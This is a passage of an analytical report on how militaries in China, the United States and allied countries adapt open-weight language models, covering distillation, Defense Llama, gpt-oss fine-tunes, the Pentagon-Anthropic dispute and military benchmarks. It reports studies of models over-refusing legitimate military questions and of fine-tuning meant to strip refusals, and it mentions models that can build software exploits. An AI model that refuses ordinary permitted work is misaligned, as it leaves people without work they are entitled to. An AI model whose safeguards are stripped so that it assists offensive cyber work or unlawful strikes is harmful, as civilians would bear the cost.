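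Reuters writes that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code. This seems unlikely, because the researchers themselves worried about third-party models, and anything they sent to GPT-3.5 would have gone to an American company. They probably used code that was safe to share for the training and kept the sensitive code for the finished model. Reuters also calls Unit 96941 a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, but Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, thinks it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because the PLA gives that service unit numbers beginning with 96.

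The researchers found no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. This is plausible for such a narrow task, especially since GPT-3.5 was already old when the paper came out in 2025. However, the test was small and could have missed a real difference. Matching GPT-3.5 at summarizing code also would not mean that the smaller model had GPT-3.5's other abilities.

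Other researchers used the same approach. A team at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to write artificial training examples for a program that classifies social media posts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. A team from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force, used InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to generate eight answers to each question. The team corrected the weaker ones by hand before training on them.

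Not all the papers are about copying American models. In one, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video with its communications cut. In another, researchers at the Academy of Military Science ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated naval operations. These were not language models, and Reuters does not identify an American teacher model in either case, so the number of papers doesn't show how many military systems were made from OpenAI's or Anthropic's outputs.

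The papers are also out of date. Cheung estimates that Chinese journals publish experiments one to two years after they are done, so most of these papers describe work with American models from 2023 and 2024. He regards the papers as a minimum for what Chinese researchers can do now. That seems reasonable, though we can't tell from an old paper whether the work continued.

The PLA may also benefit from distillation without doing any itself, because it can download models that Chinese civilians have already improved this way. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026) describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University chose about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them to make 10,750 examples in two languages, and further trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on those examples.

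Accounts differ on how much distillation has improved Chinese models. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot has denied using it to build Kimi K3, and People's Daily's *Politicizing a technical issue exposes U.S. hegemonic logic* (2026) called the American accusations unfounded and distillation a normal business practice.

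Even the US government says that distillation can pass on selected skills but cannot reproduce everything a leading model does. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who rely on it too heavily could be left waiting for breakthroughs by the companies that make the stronger models.

### Would slowing the laboratories slow the PLA?

McFaul and Bresnick conclude from the procurement notices that if US chip restrictions slow Chinese laboratories, they will eventually slow the PLA too. This is because the PLA adopts the country's most capable models, which, as far as they know, come from commercial laboratories and not the Chinese government.

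Considerable evidence supports the first two steps. Probasco and colleagues note that China's big defence companies have historically struggled with this kind of technology, which is why the PLA has turned to commercial suppliers. PLA buyers took up DeepSeek quickly in early 2025 and asked for Kimi and MiniMax a year later, which suggests that they follow what the civilian laboratories release. None of the notices that CSET or the House committees describe points to a PLA programme to train its own frontier model. This is only modest evidence that no such programme exists, because a secret one would be unlikely to advertise for bids.

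The military may also get more from the laboratories than their public weights. The House committees reported that people associated with a cyber-intelligence bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited Zhipu's headquarters in Beijing several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and Zhipu, but did not say what the visitors discussed. If Zhipu were giving the bureau unreleased models or technical help, the PLA would depend on the company more than an ordinary user of open weights does.

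Slowing Chinese laboratories would slow the PLA only where it needs better models than it already has. The PLA could go on adapting DeepSeek and Qwen models for years even if their developers released nothing more. The May 2025 laboratory request was for models of 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, well below the largest available at the time. Translation, drafting and medical records probably depend at least as much on good data, software and staff training as on the newest model.

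CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. It concludes that they can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. The House Homeland Security Committee's joint report (2026) cites an American developer's finding from September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits on its own. Exploits are programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. The model built them about as well as an American model that its maker had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone who has downloaded Zhipu's model will still have it even if the company loses its supply of chips.

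Chip controls could still limit the PLA's use of existing models by making it harder to buy hardware to run them. McFaul and Bresnick treat this as a separate mechanism. They found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but also many notices that required domestic technology, and they could not tell how many American chips the PLA uses. If the PLA can run its models on Huawei hardware, the controls might raise its costs and reduce the number of users rather than remove any particular ability.

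Their inference is therefore sound for future improvements but has little bearing on current uses. Slower progress at the laboratories would delay the next gain in cyber attack or in agents that can work through long tasks, and the delay could matter a great deal if a rival kept improving. A restraint agreement that stopped frontier training in civilian laboratories would probably also cut off the PLA's supply of better models, unless the PLA had a secret programme.

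## How do the United States and its allies use open models?

American forces also began with Llama, but with Meta's permission. On 4 November 2024, three days after Reuters reported on ChatBIT, Meta allowed US defence and intelligence agencies and their contractors to use its models. Two years later, the US military can choose from several American open-weight models, but most of its publicly known work with language models still uses closed ones.

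In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, named fourteen partner companies. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster, and Lockheed Martin was using it to write code and analyse data. Clegg argued that some open model would become a world standard whatever the United States did, and that an American one would serve the country better than a Chinese one.

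### Defense Llama

On the same day, Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, announced a military version of Llama 3. The company wrote in *Defense Llama* (2024) that it had trained the model on military doctrine, international humanitarian law, and Pentagon policy on armed conflict and the ethics of AI.

Scale AI built Defense Llama because ordinary models kept refusing to discuss war. Dan Tadross, who ran Scale's federal work and was a Marine Corps reservist, explained the problem in DefenseScoop's *Scale AI unveils 'Defense Llama' large language model for national security users*. Developers train models meant for the public to refuse questions about warfare, and the models still did so after officials installed them on classified networks. An officer running an exercise might receive advice to seek a diplomatic solution.

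Scale first fine-tuned Llama on example answers. It then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people show the model which response they would have preferred. Many of those examples followed the intelligence agencies' style guides, because officers did not trust answers that read like social media posts. Scale could do this itself because it had Llama's weights.

Tadross showed DefenseScoop how Defense Llama and an unnamed commercial model responded when asked which munition would destroy a hardened structure without harming a civilian building nearby, and what tactics Iran had used against coalition forces. The commercial model declined both questions. Defense Llama answered at length, but the points DefenseScoop quotes from its first answer are general, such as the hardness of the target and its distance from civilians. The demonstration showed that Scale had reduced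 the refusals, but it did not test whether the advice was good.

Officials could use Defense Llama only through Donovan, Scale's own platform, in controlled government environments. Tadross said some users in combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or field, already had it on certain networks, but he would not name the networks or the units. DefenseScoop reported that officials were trying it for combat planning and intelligence work. These accounts are better evidence of use than a procurement notice, although most of the information comes from Scale, which sells the model. Scale also said the model was available for integration into command-and-control systems, but that does not mean anyone had integrated it.

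Defense Llama's current status is unclear. Neither Scale nor Meta was among the companies the Pentagon chose for its classified networks in May 2026, and the models named on its main AI platform that year were all closed. Some users may still have access to Defense Llama through Donovan, but by 2026 the Pentagon's main effort had moved to other models.

### OpenAI's open weights

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but kept the training data and methods secret. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had admitted after DeepSeek's success that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness.

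The models are small enough to run in places where Kimi K3.1 Pro could not. They have about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. When they are compressed to half a byte per parameter, the larger one takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on a single data-centre chip. The smaller one takes up about 10 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop.

Military contractors soon began testing OpenAI's open-weight models. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a note on a November 2025 WIRED article, describes significant interest from the military and its suppliers in models they could run offline and customise. Lilt, one of the contractors, tested gpt-oss for translating foreign intelligence on air-gapped systems. This test does not show that an intelligence agency adopted the model.

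Another contractor, EdgeRunner AI, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b into a military model for devices with no network connection. Its paper, *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), claims that the model matches OpenAI's closed GPT-5 on the company's own tests of military tasks. The team was also working on smaller models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and experimenting with pretraining on its own collection of military text.

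### Open models on classified networks

On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The agreements cover networks for secret data (Impact Level 6) and more restricted networks (Impact Level 7). The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* does not mention open weights or name any model.

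Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the department had signed up both closed-model companies and open-source ones. He called the latter "a new effort here at the department". He probably had in mind Nvidia's family of open models, Nemotron, and whatever Reflection produced. Military users already had Defense Llama on classified networks 18 months earlier, so by "new" he may have meant that the department was now dealing directly with the developers of open models instead of leaving this to a contractor.

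The agreements are better evidence that the Pentagon has approved the tools than that it uses them. Some of the companies were still settling their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no dates or prices. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* adds that it was unclear how the department would use the tools.

Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a frontier open-weight model when it signed. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* reports that it planned to release one later in the year and had also agreed to supply the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. The model, Beam, appeared on 5 October. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes it as an option for Western governments that can't or won't use Chinese models. *Reflection's first open-weight model,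 Beam, aims at China's GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Reflection's chief executive, Misha Laskin, who has a commercial interest in open models, as saying that the only way to own intelligence is "if it's open".

Reflection AI then released Beam's weights on 16 October. Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, reports that Beam has about 500 billion parameters and comes with compressed versions, fine-tuning code, and tools for measuring how fine-tuning changes its abilities and safeguards. At half a byte per parameter, Beam would need four 80-gigabyte chips just to hold its weights, compared with at least 18 for the compressed Kimi K3.1 Pro. Deutscher doesn't mention any military users.

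Reflection trained Beam over two months on several thousand high-end chips. If it used 5,000 chips running at the H100 rate used earlier, the training run took about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if the chips were five times as fast, the total would have been below 10^26 FLOP. A treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have allowed the United States to train its own open model for classified networks.

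At the end of June 2026, Palantir, whose data-analysis software American forces use widely, announced a related project to adapt Nemotron models for US government agencies and run them on air-gapped networks (Edwards, 2026, *Palantir Unveils NVIDIA Nemotron-Powered Engine for Agencies*). According to NVIDIA's *Open Models, Closed Environments*, agencies can train the models on their own data and keep the resulting weights.

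Keeping the adapted weights matters as much as having access to the original ones. Anyone could download Llama 3, but officials could use Defense Llama only inside Scale's platform, so they still depended on Scale for the adapted version. Under Palantir's arrangement, an agency could in principle hand its model to a different contractor, but this is the sellers' account of what they plan to offer. Nvidia's examples are civilian, such as food safety and highways, and it names no military or intelligence customer.

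### The dispute with Anthropic

Michael's interest in open models came soon after a public break with Anthropic, a closed-model supplier. Anthropic had provided Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and was the first AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified systems. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of the break.

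In autumn 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on how the military could use Claude and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible.

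On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use emergency powers to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The district court later pointed out that compelling the company would have meant treating it as essential to national security rather than as a threat. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in March Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

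The courts have reached different results, partly because the laws differ. The first law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August, the district court found that Anthropic did not meet this definition and that the government had illegally punished it for its public criticism. The second law, from 2018, is broader. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under that law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why". The dissenting judge thought the law required deceptive or subversive acts, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's terms or risk the same label.

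The second designation remains in force. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

The Pentagon has been replacing Claude. On 10 September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all the work on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's military data platform, had moved months earlier. Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster, but he was not a neutral judge, since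 he had just forced the change on them. ChatGPT and Grok are both closed models.

### Would open weights have helped?

In the memorandum that justified the designation, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He had some reason to worry about the company's intentions, because an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

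The technical part of the warning was wrong. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut down a copy of Claude that the Pentagon has installed, or see what users ask it. An installed model also doesn't change on its own. In these respects, a closed model on a classified network is already much like a downloaded open one.

The appeals court answered that the military would need new versions of Claude. The majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each version.

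Open weights would have removed the original cause of the dispute, because the Pentagon could have used the model as it liked without Anthropic's agreement. It could also have kept the model after the two split. Instead, it had to move its classified work to new models within about six months. Federal News Network reported that military users were slow to give up tools that many in government considered the best available.

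But an army that downloads a model also has to wait for someone to publish a better one. Open weights let it choose among several developers for its next model, so it doesn't depend on any single company. It still depends on frontier training if it wants to keep up with the frontier. A restraint agreement would weaken this objection, because a stored model would no longer fall further behind with each new release.

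The dispute is also weaker evidence for open weights than it first appears, because the government ended the relationship, not Anthropic. Amodei repeatedly offered to help with a handover if the Pentagon wanted another supplier. The case shows that a closed developer can refuse terms an army wants, but not that it would withdraw a working model during a war.

Still, it changed how the Pentagon talks about suppliers. Michael told CNBC that relying on any one partner was "irresponsible", and presented open models as part of the solution. So far, the Pentagon has mostly responded by adding more closed models from companies willing to accept its terms.

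### How much do closed models do?

The best public numbers on military AI use come from GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its general workforce. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is available to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The War Department counted over 1.3 million users in the first five months. Kelley (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* that it had almost 1.7 million by July.

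ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's enterprise generative AI portal on 31 August. All three are approved for sensitive but unclassified data, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Typical uses include planning, logistics and travel forms. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that officials from OpenAI and the Pentagon said they did not want people to use the platform's models for combat.

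These totals count everyone who has ever used the platform, so they overstate how much the military depends on it. The department reported "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months, which means fewer than 100 million, or at most about 77 per user (under four a week). One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil could not build agents. But the department says its users have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents. Perhaps only some users can build them, or the department counts simple saved assistants as agents.

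Even with these caveats, no publicly known use of open models comes close to that of closed models. Defense Llama had "some users". The gpt-oss projects were contractors' tests. Nvidia and Reflection had permission to enter classified networks, but there are no published figures for their use. Closed models were also established in classified work, first through Claude and then through its replacements on Maven. Breaking Defense noted reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, was using Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model for its cyber abilities despite the ban. Some use of open models is probably hidden from the public, as in China, but it would have to be very large to match the closed models' known share.

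The American record is quite different from China's. PLA buyers ask for open models by name, partly because American companies will not sell them closed ones. The Pentagon can have the best closed models installed on its own secure networks, so it uses open ones mainly where it wants to retrain the model, own the result or run it on small hardware.

### Allied governments

Much less is public about how allied armed forces use open models. Meta said in 2024 that it also wanted to support the security of America's closest allies, but the access Clegg announced was for US agencies and their contractors.

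Axios reports that Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, has worked with the governments of France and Singapore, and that Reflection is helping South Korea build a "sovereign AI cloud". Neither is evidence of military use, since governments use such systems mostly for civilian work. Even a defence contract with Mistral would not show that a military uses open-weight models, because the company also sells models with private weights.

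U.S. allies may have more reason than the Pentagon to want their own copies of a model's weights. Most have no domestic frontier developer, so using a closed American model would make them depend on a foreign company and the government that regulates it.

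## How well do adapted open models do military work?

Most of the public evidence on how well adapted open models do military work comes from developers who tested their own models. The evidence is fairly strong for questions about published doctrine, where a small adapted model can perform nearly as well as a much larger one, but it is thin for most other military tasks.

### Making a defence model

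*SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026), a South Korean paper, gives the most complete public account of adapting an open model for military work, describing every step from collecting documents to testing the finished model. The researchers worked at two universities and at Hanwha Systems, a defence company that provided 96 per cent of the funding. They started with Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used the version that had been pretrained but not yet taught to follow instructions.

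The team downloaded 8,119 public documents, mostly manuals and doctrine from the US armed services, which came to about 126 million tokens. They cut the documents into passages at the section headings and removed contents pages, reference lists and near-duplicates. To filter the rest, they had language models rate 15,000 passages from 0 to 10 for military usefulness and general quality. They then trained a smaller model to predict these ratings and used it to score the whole collection. Dropping the lowest-scoring 15 per cent left about 107 million tokens.

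Training a model on manuals does not teach it to answer questions, so the team also needed example questions and answers. They took a tenth of the doctrine passages and added ten years of official defence news. For each passage, a language model picked a suitable kind of question, such as what a unit is for or when a procedure applies. It then wrote several questions of that kind and answered them from the passage, using related passages as support. This produced 255,000 pairs.

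The last component was a set of 19,000 preference pairs, each with a sound answer and a worse one to the same question. Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family, wrote the worse answers, which had to read fluently but contain a realistic fault, such as leaving something out or confusing two similar terms.

Training then ran in three stages. The model first learned to predict the next token of the doctrine, just as in its original pretraining. It next learned to produce the answers to the 255,000 questions. Finally, the team used the preference pairs in a method called direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the weights to reduce

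−log σ(0.1 × [g(better) − g(worse)])

Here g is how much the model's log-probability for an answer has changed since the start of the stage. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The total falls as the model favours the better answer over the worse one more strongly than it did at the start.

Models trained on a single subject tend to lose other skills, so the team mixed general material into every stage. In the preference stage, general pairs outnumbered military ones by about 14 to one.

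By the formula used earlier, the doctrine stage took about 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP, or roughly three hours on one H100 chip.

### What the training achieved

Park and colleagues set aside 1,200 passages for a test before training. A language model wrote 8,163 questions from them, and GPT-5 discarded those that were unclear, too easy or poorly supported by the passage. That left 2,638 questions that needed a written answer and 973 multiple-choice questions with four options. Five practitioners from a defence company checked a sample of 400 and accepted all of them, though a question could fail one criterion and still be accepted. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b marked the written answers, and the team converted its marks to a scale of 0 to 100.

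| Model | Written answers | Multiple choice (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before adaptation | 56.0 | 72.0 |
| After the doctrine stage | 60.7 | 78.5 |
| After the question-and-answer stage | 63.5 | 85.1 |
| After the preference stage (finished model) | 64.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, not adapted | 62.8 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5, not adapted | 72.3 | 92.2 |

The adapted model beat an unadapted one nearly four times its size but did worse than GPT-5. It got 14 in 100 multiple-choice questions wrong, compared with 8 for GPT-5.

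The doctrine stage contributed less than the table suggests. Training on 107 million tokens of doctrine added only about a point to each score once the model had the question-and-answer examples. When the team skipped that stage and kept the other two, the model still scored 63.5 and 84.6. Some of the improvement may come from the general examples, which the team took from the training data of Tulu-3-8B. That general model is the same size and scored 60.8 on written answers without any defence training.

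The test probably favors the adapted model in one way and GPT-5 in another. The same procedure produced the practice and test questions, so the adapted model had already trained on questions in the style of the test. But GPT-5 helped select the questions, and it probably kept those where it agreed with the answer key. It is unclear which bias is larger.

Adaptation also narrowed the gap with GPT-5 only in the areas the model was trained on. On six general tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, the finished model averaged 64.7, slightly above the 63.5 of Alibaba's own instruction-trained Qwen3-8B but well below GPT-5's 82.4. An officer would notice little difference between the finished model and GPT-5 when asking what a manual requires, but might notice a lot when asking for help with an unfamiliar problem.

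### A laptop model against GPT-5

EdgeRunner AI reports a closer result. *EdgeRunner 20B* describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million questions and answers, which language models had written from military documents and websites. The company then compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-5 on four sets of military questions. It ran each set at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting in both models that controls how much they reason before answering. EdgeRunner 20B won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven.

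| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medicine | 446 | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Loss | Win | Win |

A tie here means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and the true difference could still be large. On the cyber test at medium effort, for example, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 per cent more mistakes than GPT-5. The company's p-value of 0.42 implies a standard error of about 49 percentage points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 56 per cent fewer mistakes to 135 per cent more.

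So EdgeRunner 20B might make less than half as many cyber mistakes as GPT-5, or more than twice as many. The test's 142 questions are too few to show that the two models are equally good, because that requires ruling out any difference that would matter in practice.

The test with 5,000 questions is much more informative. EdgeRunner 20B made about 5 per cent fewer mistakes than GPT-5 at medium and high effort, and about 5 per cent more at low effort. These differences are probably real but too small for most users to notice. The loss was larger on combat medicine, where EdgeRunner 20B made about 69 per cent more mistakes than GPT-5 at high effort and 32 per cent more at medium effort, although the medium-effort result still counted as a tie. A medic with a working connection would have good reason to prefer GPT-5.

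All the authors worked for EdgeRunner AI, which sells the system. The company keeps the questions secret on national security grounds, although US service members and civil servants can ask to audit them. It also published only relative error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the two models got 60 per cent of the answers right or 95 per cent. Another language model, a descendant of Llama 3.3, marked the answers.

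AI also helped write three of the four tests, using a version of the process that produced the training data. The company removed close matches between the tests and the training data, and three Army officers checked the questions. A human expert wrote all of the cyber test, which is the smallest of the four.

The comparison is also out of date, because the company used the August 2025 version of GPT-5, which is no longer a frontier model. Even an exact tie would show only that a small open model had matched an older closed model on this kind of question.

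The practical case for the small model is stronger. Gpt-oss-20b generated 262 tokens a second on a high-end desktop graphics card, compared with 155 for GPT-5 over the internet. On a light laptop it generated 23 a second, which is slow but usable.

Fine-tuning it took some skill, though. The company made more than 40 full training runs, and small choices mattered a lot. In two otherwise identical runs, a tenfold increase in the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) more than quadrupled the mistakes on infantry questions.

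### The US Army and France

In October 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, the US Army's Research and Analysis Center was supporting a large Army experiment on classified networks. It used T0, an open language model with 3 billion parameters, to summarise documents, sort them by topic and judge their tone. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) reports that T0 often did well but struggled with text full of Army jargon.

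The centre responded by building TRACLM, a series of three models trained on more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications. For the first version, it trained a 3-billion-parameter model directly on the text. For the third, it had a larger open model turn the publications into about 500,000 questions and answers, added 300,000 general ones, and fine-tuned Mistral-7B on the mixture. Training took 26 hours on four A100 chips.

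TRACLM had the highest average score of five open models across seven tests, at 69.2 compared with 62.7 for Mistral's own instruction-trained version. Much of its lead came from a test of judging whether one sentence follows another, which is not much like Army work. On 577 questions from courses for cadets and officers, probably the most realistic of the tests, TRACLM got 69.9 per cent right. Meta's Llama-3-8B, a newer model with no special Army training, got 72.9 per cent.

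On the officer questions, Army training raised the score by about 9 points over Mistral's own version, and switching to the newer general model raised it by 12. Under a restraint agreement, armies would keep the gains from adaptation and lose only some of the gains from better base models, since small new models could stay within the limit.

A French project found similar gains and also showed what small models fail to learn. In *O_FT@EvalLLM2025*, Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues (2025), from the telecoms company Orange and the newspaper Ouest-France, adapted Mistral-7B for a competition using several thousand documents from the armed forces ministry, including internal ones. Their best version raised the score on multiple-choice defence questions from 57.5 to 65.6 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a small closed model, scored 69.1 per cent without adaptation.

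On short factual questions answered from memory, adaptation raised the score from 5.6 to only 13.2 per cent, though that beat GPT-4o-mini's 9.6 per cent. Even the best version correctly defined only about one military acronym in six. These scores support the case for supplying facts through retrieval instead of fine-tuning.

The French models did better at summarising. One version scored 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.83 for GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge. Rousseau and colleagues caution that the practice tasks and the test tasks came from the same process. They also found that extra pretraining on the ministry's documents could make the models worse. Some versions began to ramble or repeat themselves, and one scored 2.10 on summaries, compared with 3.24 for the unadapted model. Adding about 5,900 general examples in French largely fixed the problem.

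Training each of the French models used at most about 30 kilowatt-hours of electricity, roughly what an American home uses in a day. Generating the practice questions used up to twice as much.

### Planning and judgement

Plans are harder to grade than answers to doctrine questions, which can usually be checked against a manual. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* proposes judging a planning model by whether its options take account of time, space and forces, and whether an expert can refine them. It also calls for tests that reveal biases, such as a tendency to be too aggressive.

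*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It tested nine models on 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries, places and weapons removed. Each model had to recommend a course of action. Three language models then used checklists by experts in military law to mark the quality of each decision, on a scale of 0 to 1, and whether it complied with the law of war.

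| Models | Complied with the law of war | Decision quality in open country | Decision quality in cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three closed models | 85–92% | 0.88–0.94 | 0.71–0.80 |
| Three large open models | 76–82% | 0.79–0.85 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Three small open models (about 4 billion parameters) | 31–39% | 0.33–0.39 | 0.11–0.16 |

The large open models were not far behind the closed ones. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best of them, complied with the law 82 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. The gap in decision quality widened in cities and in fights between very unequal forces.

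The small models did badly everywhere. They often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects such places. They also took about 30 seconds to reach a decision, longer than the five-second limit Li and colleagues had set for use in combat.

Compression made the small models worse. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of sixteen cut one model's legal compliance from 31 to 7.5 per cent. This matters for anyone who wants to run a compressed model in a vehicle, but it doesn't apply to every model. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b with most of its weights already in a four-bit format, and EdgeRunner AI returned its version to that format after training.

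The ranking may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the three judges were GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which were among the nine models tested. Claude and GPT came first and second overall, and DeepSeek came first among the open models. Second, Li and colleagues discarded scenarios that models seemed to have memorised in training, but they could run the more rigorous check only on open models. Closed models may therefore have memorised more of the remaining battles.

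Li and colleagues tested no adapted models, which is their study's biggest limitation for military users. Their results don't show whether training like SALUTE's would improve a model's plans. Such training might teach a model which sites the law protects, since the models mostly broke the law because they didn't recognize that a rule applied. It seems less likely to help a model weigh a risky attack against a slow one, because no manual settles that choice.

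Other military tests add little evidence about open models. JointStaffBench tests knowledge of US joint publications (doctrine shared by all the services) rather than planning. According to EdgeRunner AI's paper, its full set of questions is closed to people outside the military. In 2025, the public page of GovBench, the group behind JointStaffBench, listed a collection of joint publications but no scores. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) turns American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics into multiple-choice questions, so it tests whether a model knows the rules, which is easier than following them in a plan.

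Only closed models took the most demanding exam. In early 2026, faculty at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok the oral exam that its senior officers take. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that all four passed without seeing the course materials. Claude averaged an A and the others a B+.

The eight examiners knew they were questioning AI systems, and Boyce and colleagues do not think passing the exam proves that a model has the judgement command requires. But follow-up questions exposed weaknesses that a written test could miss. Gemini, for example, began well but became repetitive as the exam went on. An open model that does well on multiple-choice questions could have the same problem.

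### Will the model answer at all?

A model may refuse a question it could answer, a problem Scale AI set out to solve with Defense Llama. In March 2026, EdgeRunner AI published a study of how common such refusals are, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026). It tested 34 models, three of them the company's own, on 221 questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions without help from AI, choosing realistic, legitimate ones that a model was likely to treat as unsafe.

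| Model | Weights | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 66.7% |
| EdgeRunner Medium | Company's own, from an open Mistral model | 63.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Open | 54.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 46.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 38.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | Open | 28.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 4.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B | Company's own, from gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 3.0% |
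| GPT-5 Nano | Closed | 1.5% |

EdgeRunner 20B answered no more of the questions than its base model did. Fine-tuning on 1.6 million military records taught it a good deal about the armed forces but did not make it refuse less often. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company built from a Mistral model, answered more than 20 times as many. The choice of base model therefore matters a great deal, and open weights alone do not guarantee that a model will answer.

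These results also qualify the comparison with GPT-5, because a soldier using EdgeRunner 20B could get good answers about doctrine but almost none to the questions that the veterans wrote. Owners of a model's weights can change this behaviour with a small measured loss of performance on other military tasks.

In ordinary work, a soldier would meet fewer refusals than the answer rates suggest, because the veterans picked questions likely to cause them. WARBENCH's scenarios involved lethal force but were not selected to cause refusals, and the most reluctant model refused 18 per cent of them. FitzGerald and colleagues also counted answers whether or not they were right, so DeepSeek R1's first place among the public models is not evidence of its accuracy. The company also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells military models as an alternative to general ones.

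### Which tasks do open models already serve?

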